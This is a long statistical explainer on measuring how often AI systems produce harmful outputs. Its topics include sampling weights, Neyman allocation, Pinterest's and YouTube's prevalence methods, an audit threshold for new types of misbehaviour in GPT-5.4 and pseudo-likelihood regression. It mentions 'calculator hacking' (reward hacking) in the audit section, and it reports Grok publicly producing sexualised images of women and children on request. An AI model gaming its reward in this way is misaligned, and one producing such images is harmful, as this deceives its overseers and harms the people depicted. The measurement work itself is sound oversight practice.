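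An analyst with no good value to borrow can calculate how large the design effect would have to be to change the conclusion. *Lipid Indicators and Low Bone Mass Among Taiwanese Adults* reports such critical design effects because the data needed for proper intervals were unavailable. Suppose the company wants to use the clean sample of 10,000 turns to claim that the rate is below 0.1%. The upper limit is 3 × design effect/10,000, which reaches 0.1% at a design effect of 3.3. With ten turns per user, this corresponds to a ρ of 0.26. Readers can then judge whether this harm is likely to be more concentrated within users than a ρ of 0.26 implies.

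### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour

A company may also want to know whether a new model misbehaves in a way that nobody has thought to measure. Before examining GPT-5.4's production data, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above a certain rate. They derived that rate from four numbers:

- a sample of about 700,000 items
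- at least 10 occurrences in the sample before they count on the audit to find a type
- at most 10 new types
- a total error probability of 5%.

A type with ten expected occurrences would not be common enough, because chance would leave it with nine or fewer in almost half of all samples. The team therefore looked for the lowest rate θ at which the chance of nine or fewer occurrences is acceptably small. With up to ten types, each one can have an error probability of 5%/10 = 0.5%, since the chance of missing at least one type cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The condition is

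Pr[Binomial(700,000, θ) ≤ 9] ≤ 0.005.

For an event this rare, the binomial distribution is almost identical to a Poisson distribution whose mean is the expected number of occurrences in the sample, 700,000 × θ. The chance of nine or fewer occurrences falls to 0.5% when the mean reaches 20, so the threshold is 20/700,000, or 0.00286%. Allowing for only one new type would lower the expected number at the threshold to 15.7 and the threshold to 0.0022%.

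The audit of GPT-5.4 found no new type of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis. The audit could still have missed much rarer behaviour. For example, the team's graders found extremist content in 0.8 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2. A new misbehaviour at that rate would have only about a 6% chance of occurring at least ten times in 700,000 items.

The threshold also depends on the audit finding every type that occurs ten or more times, and there is little evidence on whether it does. The team showed that its audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but describes this as limited evidence from one relatively common behaviour. At GPT-5.4's rate, calculator hacking would occur about 250 times in 700,000 items. If the audit could find a type only after 20 occurrences, the expected number of occurrences would have to be 33, and the threshold would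 rise to 0.0048%.

Clustering is not a problem for OpenAI's calculation, because the team sampled turns uniformly. If it had sampled users instead, the threshold could have been considerably higher. Suppose each affected user supplies ten sampled turns, all of which show the new behaviour. One affected user is enough to reach ten occurrences, so the count falls below ten only if the sample contains no affected users. The chance of that is 0.5% when the expected number of affected users in the sample is −ln(0.005), or about 5.3. Those users would supply about 53 turns, which raises the threshold to 53/700,000, or about 0.0076%.

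This is 2.6 times the original threshold. The increase is smaller than a design effect of about 10 might suggest because the requirement of ten occurrences was already hard to meet with independent turns, whereas one affected user now meets it alone. If each affected user supplied 20 turns instead, the sample would still need 5.3 affected users on average, but they would supply 106 turns, and the threshold would be 0.015%.

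### Two estimates of Grok's sexualised images

Outsiders can use the same methods when an AI system's outputs are public. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) describes a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million from 29 December to 8 January. The Center judged 12,995 (65%) to be sexualised, and 101 of these to show children. Scaling up to all 4.6 million images gives estimates of about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children.

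The Clopper–Pearson interval for 101 cases in 20,000 is 0.41% to 0.61%, or about 19,000 to 28,000 images of children. The symmetric interval gives the same limits to the nearest thousand, and the count is above the minimum of 80 that Cochran sets for using it when proportions are very small. Because the Center describes its sample as random, the interval needs no adjustment for users who asked for many similar images. For all sexualised images, the 95% interval is only 0.7 percentage points either side of 65%, or 2.97 to 3.03 million images.

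*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), separately estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized. The Center's total is about two-thirds higher. By comparison, sampling error could change even its count of images of children, which are much rarer, by only about a fifth in either direction.

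Part of the gap comes from the difference in periods. The Times covered 31 December to 8 January, two fewer days than the Center, but its total was only about 200,000 images smaller. Even if all of those images were sexualised, about a million of the 1.2 million difference would remain.

The definitions probably explain more. The Times counted only sexualised images of women and called its estimate conservative. The Center counted photorealistic images of men, women and children, and included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* gives a rough idea of how much the restriction to women matters. It examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. If women made up the same proportion of the Center's sexualised images, counting only women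 would lower its estimate from 65% to about 53%, halfway to the Times's figure.

The remaining difference could come from what each organisation considered sexual or from errors by the AI models that labelled the images. The Times used two models on 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center also used an AI tool, but for images of children it manually confirmed that the person was clearly under 18. This check removes false alarms but doesn't find images the tool missed, so the true number of images of children could be above 28,000 even if the sample was random.

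## Can sampling be aimed at risky conversations without biasing the rate?

When harm is rare, nearly all the labelling effort in a random sample goes to harmless conversations. If the company has a risk score for every conversation, for example from an automatic classifier, it can sample high-scoring conversations more often and use weights to correct for the oversampling. The score affects only a conversation's chance of being sampled, and a separate, more careful labeller decides whether the conversation is harmful. A poor classifier makes such an estimate less precise but can't bias it (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*).

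Suppose a classifier flags 1% of conversations. Of the flagged conversations 5% are harmful, and of the rest 0.01% are. The prevalence is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01% = 0.0599%, and the classifier misses about one harmful conversation in six. If the company treats the two groups as strata, with shares Wₕ of the log, rates Pₕ and nₕ labels each, the earlier variance formula for strata becomes

Var(P̂) = Σ Wₕ²Pₕ(1 − Pₕ)/nₕ.

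The table compares four ways to spend 10,000 labels. The relative standard error is the standard error divided by the prevalence.

| Design | Labels in the flagged group | Harmful conversations found, on average | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 100 | 6 | 41% |
| Best split | 1,804 | 91 | 20% |
| Even split | 5,000 | 251 | 24% |
| Split in proportion to expected harm | 8,347 | 418 | 41% |

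The best split, called *Neyman allocation*, makes nₕ proportional to Wₕ√(Pₕ(1 − Pₕ)). It puts only 18% of the labels in the flagged group, though that is 18 times the group's share of the log. A simple random sample would need about 41,000 labels to be as precise.

The design in the last row finds 70 times as many harmful conversations as the simple random sample but is no more precise. This is because when nₕ is proportional to WₕPₕ, the variance is exactly P(1 − P)/n, the same as for a simple random sample. For rare harms, the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the risk. The flagged conversations are 500 times as likely to be harmful, so the company should sample them about 22 times as often.

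Under the best split, the harmful conversations that the score misses are a sixth of the harm but account for 82% of the variance. Each harmful conversation sampled from the unflagged group counts as much as 22 from the flagged group, and the sample contains only 0.8 harmful unflagged conversations on average. Whether it contains none, one or two moves the estimate far more than any variation among the 90 harmful conversations from the flagged group. Even if the company knew the flagged group's rate exactly and used all 10,000 labels on the unflagged group, the relative standard error would be 16.5%.

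A company that wants to improve its classifier for this purpose should therefore focus on missing fewer harmful conversations. Halving the number missed while flagging the same number of conversations overall would reduce the error from 20% to 15.5%, whereas flagging half as many conversations while catching the same harmful ones would reduce it only to 19%.

### Choosing the split without knowing the rates

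The best split depends on the rates the company is trying to measure. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021), which applies Neyman allocation to Reddit comments, notes that √(P(1 − P)) is unknown before sampling.

One solution is a pilot sample. Wei and colleagues label a fixed number of items in each stratum, estimate the rates, and allocate the remaining labels accordingly. A pilot of 500 unflagged conversations in the example would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time, and with an estimated rate of zero, the group would get no more labels. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each stratum's pilot. In the example, this would raise the estimated unflagged rate to 0.2%, which is far too high, and the flagged group would get no labels beyond its pilot of 500. But the relative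 standard error would still be about 23.5%, so a rough allocation is usually good enough.

They tested the method on 1.7 million comments from news sites, where 4.1% of the comments that a simple keyword filter had let through were toxic. The best choices of strata and allocation cut the number of labels needed by up to half, and the worst did no better than random sampling. They recommend strata with equal numbers of items.

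YouTube uses past results to set its sample sizes instead. According to *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google commissioned, the company divides views into four strata by the video's risk score and a fifth for videos without a score, such as very recent uploads. It resets the sample sizes every day using the rates from the previous 90 days. Using earlier data also avoids a small bias that can arise when pilot labels both determine the allocation and count towards the estimate.

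Barnett's illustration has a violation rate of 0.2% and 4,000 labels. The lowest-risk stratum contains 80% of the views and a fifth of the violations, but it gets 52.5% of the labels. The stratified estimate has a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample. Splitting each of the four scored strata in two lowers the standard error only to 0.052.

### Pinterest's sampling system

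A company can also give every item its own selection probability, with no strata at all. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, which has run it daily for more than a year. Their prevalence is the share of a day's impressions (views) that went to violating content. If item j had Cⱼ impressions, and Yⱼ is 1 if it violates the policy and 0 if it does not, the prevalence is

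θ = ΣCⱼYⱼ / ΣCⱼ.

Each item gets a selection weight, which is larger for items the system should sample more often:

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε).

Here sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly selection depends on impressions and risk, respectively. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, selection depends only on impressions, and with both at 1, it depends on the product of impressions and score. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. Items without a score, which are often new, are assigned one, such as the day's median, so they stay in the sampling frame.

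The system then draws m items from a stream that may contain tens of millions, using *weighted reservoir sampling*, which takes one pass and holds at most m items in memory. Each item j gets a random key, −log(U)/wⱼ, where wⱼ is its selection weight and U is a new random number between 0 and 1. The system keeps the m items with the smallest keys. An item with twice the selection weight of another is twice as likely to have the smallest key of all.

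To estimate prevalence, Dobi and colleagues mainly use the *Hansen–Hurwitz* ratio. It is designed for draws with replacement, where an item can come up more than once and counts each time. If pⱼ = wⱼ/Σw is the chance of selecting item j on any one draw, the estimate is

θ̂ = Σ(CᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/pᵢ), summed over the m draws.

For the variance, they calculate a residual for each draw, rᵢ = Cᵢ(Yᵢ − θ̂)/pᵢ. Writing X̂ for the average of Cᵢ/pᵢ and r̄ for the average residual,

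Var(θ̂) ≈ Σ(rᵢ − r̄)² / (m(m − 1)X̂²).

When ν and γ are both 1 and ε is negligible, the impressions cancel and each draw has a weight proportional to 1/s. Suppose 1,000 draws include 200 items with a score of 0.5, of which 20 violate the policy, and 800 with a score of 0.05, of which two do. The higher-scoring draws get a weight of 2 and the lower-scoring draws a weight of 20, so the estimate is (20 × 2 + 2 × 20)/(200 × 2 + 800 × 20) = 0.49%, while the raw share of violations in the sample is 2.2%. The standard error is 0.18 percentage points. The two low-scoring violations account for half of the estimate and 90% of its variance.

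Pinterest can calculate many breakdowns from one sample because it stores each sampled item's impressions by country, content age and surface, such as the home feed or search. An item with 900 views in the home feed and 100 in search counts as 900 views in the home-feed rate and 100 in the search rate. Analysts can calculate a new breakdown later without drawing or labelling another sample, but the rate for a small segment will be imprecise if few sampled items appeared there.

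### How much precision does Pinterest gain?

In production, sampling by both impressions and risk, rather than by impressions alone, raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues conclude that this reduces the number of labels needed for a given margin of error. It probably does, but the variance could have fallen by at most these factors. The actual gain depends on how many violating items have low scores, as the last row of the earlier table shows. If Pinterest's scores were accurate probabilities of a violation, γ = 1 would bring no gain for rare violations, and γ = ½ would be close to ideal.

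Their simulation, in which 0.5% of 300,000 items violate the policy, does show narrower intervals. Its settings imply an interval about half as wide as sampling by impressions alone would give. But the simulated score rarely misses violations, with only about one violating item in 6,000 scoring below 0.2, the average for harmless items. A real classifier that missed one violating item in six would narrow the interval less.

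Pinterest's dashboards also report Kish's effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa² with a = C/p, to warn staff about uneven weights. This measure is unreliable here because harm is related to the weights. With the simulation's settings, it would be about 38% of the number of labels, even though the estimate is as precise as one from 3.6 times as many items sampled by impressions alone. The interval from the variance formula is a better guide to precision if the sample contains enough low-scoring violations.

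Changing the risk model should change the width of the interval but not, on average, the estimate. Pinterest checks this at each update by running the old and new scores side by side. The team reports that it can typically detect relative shifts of 5% to 6.5% in true prevalence with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy area. It also finds that labelling decisions and changes in topics often cause more of the day-to-day movement than sampling error does, and a larger sample would not remove their effects.

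### What carries over to chat logs

Selection weights, reservoir sampling, the ratio estimator and stored breakdowns would all work for a log of conversations. A company could score every assistant turn, sample turns using a power of the score as the selection weight, and use the same labels to report rates by product, language and day.

The main difference is that Pinterest samples pieces of content, so one label covers every view of a popular Pin. An assistant turn usually has one reader, so there is no impression count to weight by and a label covers only one view. Sampling conversations by their number of turns is only superficially similar, because one turn can be harmful while the others are not, so one label can't cover them all.

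The variance formula is for independent draws, so it works for the rate in a given log if the company samples turns directly. If the company samples users first, it needs the earlier formula for sampled users. Dobi and colleagues leave estimating the share of users who saw at least one violating item to future work, for which they suggest sampling users and then impressions within users.

Reservoir sampling also never selects an item twice, whereas the Hansen–Hurwitz formula assumes draws with replacement. The difference is negligible when selection probabilities are small. But if a viral Pin would come up three times on average in m draws with replacement, the reservoir can still hold it only once, so the formula would give it about a third of its proper weight. Dobi and colleagues offer an alternative that uses the item's actual inclusion probability, approximately 1 − exp(−wⱼτ), where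 τ is the largest key in the sample. This problem is less likely with chat turns because they have no viral impression counts, though extreme risk scores could also cause it.

### Conversations that the sample can't or almost never reaches

If the company in the first example labelled only flagged conversations, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.05% instead of 0.06%. No weighting could recover the missing sixth, and the margin of error would not reflect it. Similar gaps arise when a product has no risk score or when the classifier doesn't support a language. Meta's *Prevalence*, a page last updated in March 2025, states that the company does not sample every part of Facebook or Instagram for every type of violation. Its measurements cover surfaces with more than 90% of views and exclude private conversations, so the published rates apply only to the covered part.

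A very small inclusion probability meets the requirement but causes much the same trouble in practice. Pinterest's simulation sets ε to one millionth. An item with a score of zero would get 200,000 times the weight of an equally popular item with a score of 0.2. Such items would almost never enter the sample, but a single violating one could dominate the estimate.

A larger floor solves this with little loss of precision. If the company draws half its sample uniformly and half in proportion to risk, no conversation can have more than twice the weight it would have in a simple random sample. In the first example, the relative standard error would be about 22.5%, close to the 20% achieved by the best split.

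### A single case with a large weight

Even a sensible design can mislead when the sample includes few harmful conversations from the low-risk group. With the even split and a log of 10 million conversations, each flagged conversation in the sample has a weight of 20 and each unflagged one a weight of 1,980. The 5,000 labeled unflagged conversations have a 61% chance of including no harmful ones. If they include none, the estimate is about 0.050%, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.044% to 0.056%, which excludes the true rate of 0.060%. If they include one, the estimate rises to about 0.070%.

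The sample's total of about 250 harmful conversations easily passes the previous section's rule of thumb of 80 cases, but the relevant count is the number in the stratum that drives the variance. A safer approach is to calculate an upper limit for each group separately and add the two. With no harmful conversations among the 5,000 unflagged ones, the 97.5% upper limit for that group is about 3.7/5,000, and adding the corresponding limit for the flagged group gives 0.13% for the whole log. This is more than twice the true rate because the sample provides little information about the harmful conversations the classifier misses.

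Dobi and colleagues also warn that a few high-weight items can shift a daily estimate when violations are very rare. They keep the sampled items so that staff can check whether a sudden rise is real or comes from one high-weight item.

Some analysts instead *trim* the weights, reducing any weight above a chosen maximum to that maximum. If the company caps weights at 500 in the even split, the 990 unflagged harmful conversations in the log contribute only about 250 to the estimated total on average. Dividing by the 10 million conversations in the log then gives an average estimate of 0.0525% instead of 0.0599%. The typical error, counting both bias and chance, falls from 0.014 to 0.009 percentage points, so trimming can be worthwhile for a small sample. But the bias doesn't shrink with more labels if the cap stays at a quarter of the proper weight, and the usual interval doesn't account for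 it.

Trimming is much more dangerous with a ratio estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights. The trimmed weights add up to only 2.6 million, because most of the weight belonged to harmless unflagged conversations, so the estimate is about 0.20%, more than three times the true rate. In a sample aimed at risk, trimming pulls the ratio towards the raw share of harmful conversations in the sample, which here is 2.5%. If the company trims at all, it should divide by the known size of the log instead. It would be better to design the sample so that extreme weights don't arise.

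### Following up users who break the rules

The company could also find more harmful conversations without a risk score, by labelling a random sample and, whenever it finds a harmful conversation, labelling all the others from the same user. This is a form of *adaptive cluster sampling*, which Thompson (1989) proposed in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* for rare populations that clump together, such as endangered birds. An observer who sees one of the birds at a site also searches the neighbouring sites, and continues outwards from any site where more turn up. *Sampling designs for epidemic prevalence estimation* (Zhang, 2020) applies the idea to infections by tracing the contacts of people who test positive.

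The raw share of harmful conversations in the enlarged sample is biased upwards. Suppose a log contains 1 million conversations, 20 per user, and 100 of the users have ten harmful conversations each, so the prevalence is 0.1%. The company selects each conversation with a probability of 1%, then adds all the other conversations of every user who has a harmful one in the sample. The sample grows from about 10,000 conversations to 10,180, while the number of harmful ones rises from about 10 to 96, so the raw share is 0.94%.

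The simplest correction is to use only the original sample for the rate. PNNL's *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean*, a guide to environmental sampling software, confirms that this is unbiased. To use the extra labels as well, the company needs the probability that the original sample would lead it to each user's harmful conversations. For a user with k of them, this is

α = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^k,

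or 9.6% when k is ten. The estimated number of harmful conversations in the log is the sum of k/α over the users found. On average the company finds 9.6 such users, and 9.6 × 10/0.096 gives the correct total of 1,000.

This only works if the company follows up completely. If it stops after five conversations, it doesn't know k and can't calculate α. It also has to divide by the known size of the log, because it can't work out the inclusion probability of every harmless conversation. For example, a harmless conversation in the original sample could also have entered through a harmful one that the company never saw. Zhang (2021), in *Graph sampling*, explains that these unknown probabilities don't affect the total, since a harmless case contributes zero whatever its weight.

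The extra labels reduce the standard error only slightly, from 0.0315 to 0.0308 percentage points. Thompson shows that one version of his estimator is more precise than simple random sampling only if outcomes vary enough within the groups that the follow-up uncovers. Harmful conversations all have the outcome 1, so this version gives exactly the same estimate as the original sample. The version with α improves on that estimate only when the original sample would often reach the same user's harmful conversations more than once, which is unlikely when the sample covers a small share of the log.

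Follow-up is more useful for finding cases than for estimating their prevalence. *Sequential adaptive strategies for sampling rare clustered populations* (Mecatti, Sismanidis and colleagues, 2023) makes finding more patients an explicit aim of tuberculosis surveys, because doctors can treat the people they find. An earlier national survey in Vietnam found only 221 cases among 61,763 participants. An AI company can likewise use follow-up to stop repeated misuse. It can also use the complete histories to measure how concentrated harm is within users. If it weights each user by 1/α, this gives it a better value of ρ for planning its next sample.

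## What is a pseudo-likelihood, and what does it add to a weighted rate?

A weighted sample gives the rate for the whole log, but a company often also wants to compare, for instance, two versions of its AI model. Changes in traffic can distort such a comparison. In this example, the company releases a new version just as its coding tool becomes more popular.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
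| Harmful turns in the chat app | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Harmful turns in the coding tool | 0.40% | 0.32% |
| Coding tool's share of all turns | 20% | 50% |
| Harmful turns overall | 0.16% | 0.20% |

The new version's rate of harmful outputs is a fifth lower than the old version's in each product, but its overall rate is a quarter higher because more of the traffic now comes from the coding tool, where harm is more common. A regression can compare the versions with the mix of products held fixed. Analysts use a *pseudo-likelihood* to fit such a regression to a sample with unequal weights.

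### From a likelihood to a pseudo-likelihood

A logistic regression gives each turn a probability pᵢ of being harmful:

ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = β₀ + β₁ × (new version) + β₂ × (coding tool).

Each variable in brackets is 1 if the description fits the turn and 0 otherwise. The left side is the log of the odds of harm, so e^β₁ is the odds under the new version divided by the odds under the old one, within the same product. For rare harms this is almost the ratio of the rates, here 0.8.

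The likelihood of a set of coefficients is the probability they give to the labels in the sample. If the turns are independent, its logarithm is

ℓ(β) = Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)],

where yᵢ is again 1 for a harmful turn. The log pseudo-likelihood multiplies each turn's term by its sampling weight:

ℓ_w(β) = Σ wᵢ[yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

To find the maximum, the analyst differentiates with respect to each coefficient. The derivative of ln pᵢ is (1 − pᵢ)xᵢ and that of ln(1 − pᵢ) is −pᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ lists the turn's variables, with a 1 for the intercept β₀. Harmful and harmless turns therefore both contribute wᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ, and at the maximum these contributions cancel out:

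Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ = 0.

This is the *weighted score equation*. It has one line for each coefficient, and software solves it by successive approximation.

If the regression has only an intercept, xᵢ is 1 and every turn has the same probability p. The equation becomes Σ wᵢyᵢ = p Σ wᵢ, so

p = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

which is the Hájek rate. Adding variables doesn't change the overall rate either. The intercept's line of the equation still requires Σ wᵢpᵢ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, so the weighted average of the fitted probabilities is always the Hájek rate.

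A regression fitted by pseudo-likelihood is more useful than a weighted rate for making comparisons. In the example, the analyst can apply both versions' fitted probabilities to the old mix of products, which gives 0.16% for the old version and 0.128% for the new one. With only two products, separate weighted rates would work just as well. But five products, 20 languages and two versions make 200 combinations, most of which would have few or no harmful turns in the sample. A regression needs only 25 coefficients, because it assumes that the ratio between the versions is the same in every product and language. Even so, a language with no harmful turns in the sample has no finite coefficient, so the analyst has to merge it with others or use a multilevel model.

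### Origins and other meanings

According to Lumley and Scott (2017), in *Fitting Regression Models to Survey Data*, Fuller developed the weighted approach for linear regression in 1975 and Binder extended it to other regressions in 1983. Logistic regression was harder because its coefficients have no explicit formula. Binder's earlier paper, *On the variances of asymptotically normal estimators from complex surveys* (1981), deals with the variance of such estimators. Parker, Janicki and Holan (2019), in *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation*, credit pseudo-likelihood analysis of surveys to Binder's 1983 paper and Skinner's 1989 work.

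"Pseudo-likelihood" has other meanings in statistics. In spatial statistics, following Julian Besag's work in the 1970s, it is the product of each observation's probability given its neighbours. It replaces a likelihood that is too hard to calculate, and it doesn't need sampling weights. Statisticians now class it as a composite likelihood, a family that also includes products over pairs of observations. *Pseudo empirical likelihood*, which *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) traces to Chen and Sitter in 1999, does use survey weights, but it assigns a probability to each sampled observation instead of assuming a model such as logistic regression.

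### What the coefficients describe

As Parker and colleagues note, the log pseudo-likelihood is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the log-likelihood for the whole population. The coefficients that maximize it therefore estimate those the company would get if it labelled the entire log and fitted the same regression without weights. Lumley and Scott call this target the *census parameter*.

The target exists even if the regression is wrong, but it may then be hard to interpret. Suppose the old version's rate is 0.1% in both products, and the new version halves it in the chat app but doubles it in the coding tool. The two versions have equal traffic and the same mix of products. If 80% of turns come from the chat app, a regression that assumes the same ratio of new rate to old rate in both products gives a ratio of 0.8. If 50% do, it gives 1.25. The new version therefore looks safer or less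 safe depending on the mix of traffic, even though its rate in each product is the same in both cases.

In *Using Sample Survey Weights in Multiple Regression Analyses of Stratified Samples*, DuMouchel and Duncan (1981) warn about applying such blended coefficients to other populations and recommend looking for missing terms. Here the missing term is an interaction between version and product, which lets each product have its own ratio.

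In *A design-sensitive approach to fitting regression models with complex survey data*, Kott (2018) objects that most analysts don't think of the fit to a full census as their target. He proposes a model in which the errors only have to average zero and be uncorrelated with the explanatory variables, a condition that rarely fails. For logistic regression, his estimates are the same as those from the pseudo-likelihood, so the dispute is about how to interpret them.

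### Why the usual standard errors and tests fail

The pseudo-likelihood differs from a true likelihood, which is the probability of the sampled labels. The pseudo-likelihood counts a turn with a weight of 1,980 as if the company had labelled 1,980 independent turns and got the same result each time. It also ignores any dependence between sampled turns.

In the previous section's even split, the company labelled 5,000 flagged conversations and 5,000 others from a log of 10 million, so the weights add up to 10 million. Software that treats the weights as counts would give the estimated rate a standard error of 0.0008 percentage points, as if the company had labelled the whole log. The correct standard error is 0.014 percentage points, more than 18 times as large.

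Rescaling the weights to add up to the sample size improves the standard errors and leaves the coefficients unchanged, because a constant factor cancels out of the score equation. Kong, Parker and colleagues (2026) rescale this way in *A Bayesian Approach to Unit-level Dependent Multi-type Survey Data* to prevent overconfident results. Lumley and Scott note that the standard errors are then usually of the right order of magnitude, though still incorrect. In the even split, the standard error would be 0.024 points, which is too large because the formula ignores the precision gained by sampling risky conversations more often. In a sample of users, it would usually be too small.

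Likelihood-ratio tests have the same problem. The test statistic is twice the difference between the maximum log-likelihoods with and without a variable, so doubling every weight doubles the statistic without adding information. In an example from *Hypotheses Testing from Complex Survey Data Using Bootstrap Weights* (2019), the naive test of a coefficient for after-school education gave a p-value that rounded to zero, while corrected tests gave p-values of 0.02 to 0.03.

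The correction for a single coefficient rescales the weights to average 1 and divides the statistic by the coefficient's design effect. For example, a design effect of 3 reduces a statistic of 6 to 2, which raises the p-value from 0.014 to 0.16. When a test covers several coefficients, each with its own design effect, Lumley and Scott divide the statistic by the average design effect and adjust the reference distribution. In their examples from a US health survey, the average design effect was between 2 and 3 for regressions of high blood pressure and between 5 and 6 for regressions of salt intake.

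### A variance built from users

The correct variance starts from the score equation. Let U(β) be the weighted sum Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ. It is zero at the estimate β̂, but at the whole-log coefficients β it varies from sample to sample. A straight-line approximation between the two points gives

β̂ − β ≈ A⁻¹U(β), where A = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The variance of the coefficients is therefore approximately

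Var(β̂) ≈ A⁻¹BA⁻¹,

where B is the variance of U(β) over possible samples. Statisticians call this a *sandwich variance* because B lies between two copies of A⁻¹.

If the company first drew m users, the analyst estimates B by adding up the score terms within each user:

uⱼ = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)xᵢ, summed over the labelled turns of user j

B̂ = m/(m − 1) × Σ uⱼuⱼᵀ, summed over the sampled users.

In a stratified sample, the analyst subtracts the stratum's average from each uⱼ, calculates B̂ for each stratum, and adds the results. If the company sampled turns directly, each turn takes the place of a user in the calculation.

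The formula assumes that the totals uⱼ are independent between sampled users, which holds if the company draws users independently. It allows any dependence between one user's turns, because it adds up each user's turns before squaring. Kott derives the same kind of formula from a model in which errors are uncorrelated between primary sampling units. Conditions that users share, such as a faulty update, would violate that model's assumption.

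If the model has only an intercept, uⱼ is the weighted excess of harmful turns from the earlier formula for sampled users, and the sandwich estimator gives the same standard error for the rate. In the example of 100 users with seven harmful turns out of 1,000, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points. Calculating the 95% interval on the log-odds scale and converting it back gives 0.2% to 2.5%. This interval can't fall below zero, and it is close to the Korn–Graubard interval of 0.1% to 2.3%. The log-odds interval can't be calculated for a sample without harmful turns, because the estimated log-odds would be minus infinity.

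Survey software usually bases the multiplier for such intervals on degrees of freedom equal to the number of primary sampling units minus the number of strata, which is 99 here. Kott finds no justification for this rule in sampling theory. The rule is especially doubtful for rare harms. Only three of the 100 users had any harmful turns, so the variance estimate is much less stable than 99 degrees of freedom would imply.

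### Informative sampling

Sampling is *informative* if a unit's chance of selection is related to the outcome even after accounting for the variables in the regression. Iparragirre, Barrio and colleagues (2023) stress in *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* that this depends on the regression as well as the sampling design, so the same sample can be informative for one analysis and not for another.

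The even split makes the sampling strongly informative for a regression with only an intercept, where the estimated rate without weights is 2.5% instead of 0.06%. Adding product or language as a variable would not solve this, because the sample would still contain too many flagged conversations within each product and language.

Adding the flag itself to the unweighted regression would correct the estimate. Within each of the two groups, every conversation had the same chance of selection, so the regression correctly estimates their rates, 5% and 0.01%. Averaging these rates using the groups' shares of the log, 1% and 99%, gives 0.06% again.

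However, including the flag changes what a comparison means. Suppose the classifier scores the AI system's replies as well as the users' requests. A new version lowers the share of flagged conversations from 1% to 0.5%, while the rates within the flagged and unflagged groups stay the same. Both versions have equal traffic, and flagged conversations are 99 times as likely to enter the sample as others, as in the even split.

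| Regression | Old version | New version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, without the flag | 0.060% | 0.035% | 0.58 |
| Unweighted, without the flag | 2.5% | 1.7% | 0.67 |
| Unweighted, with the flag | 5% if flagged, 0.01% if not | 5% if flagged, 0.01% if not | 1.00 |

The weighted regression gives the true ratio. The last row is also correct, but it compares the versions among conversations with the same flag. The new version improves only by producing fewer flagged conversations, so holding the flag fixed hides the improvement. Lumley and Scott point out that, in general, a design variable must be suitable as a predictor, not just available.

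### The case for leaving weights out

Some statisticians prefer unweighted regressions when the design allows them. If the regression is correct and includes every variable that affected selection, weighted and unweighted fits estimate the same coefficients, and the unweighted fit is usually more precise. Kish's factor roughly measures the precision lost by weighting. It was 1.36 in the earlier example of weights in the ratio 4 to 1. DuMouchel and Duncan quote an upper limit for linear regression with equal error variances. If the largest weight is R times the smallest, weighting can multiply a coefficient's variance by at most (1 + R)²/(4R). This limit is 1.56 when R is 4 and about 25 when R is 99, as in the even split.

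Parker and colleagues consider the condition hard to meet in practice, because analysts rarely know all the design variables or how they relate to the outcome. An AI company that designed its own sample can store every variable it used. But if selection depends on a continuous risk score, the regression must still correctly describe how harm rises with the score, which is difficult.

Lumley and Scott compared weighted and unweighted regressions on data from the same health survey. For high blood pressure, the two gave similar coefficients, but many of the weighted standard errors were much larger, for example 0.19 instead of 0.09 for the difference between non-Hispanic Black and Mexican Hispanic participants. They considered an unweighted regression with random effects reasonable there. For salt intake, the coefficients changed. The difference in sodium between non-Hispanic White and Mexican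 Hispanic men was 0.04 grams a day with weights and 0.25 without, so they preferred the weighted regression.

Iparragirre and colleagues used two artificial populations, modelled on Basque surveys of companies and residents, to test whether regressions should be weighted. They drew 500 samples from each population using the surveys' own designs, then compared the estimates from three methods with the coefficients from the full population. They recommend weighting, and their results support it when the target is those full-population coefficients (the census parameter). Someone who wants to explain behaviour beyond that population may prefer to improve the regression instead.

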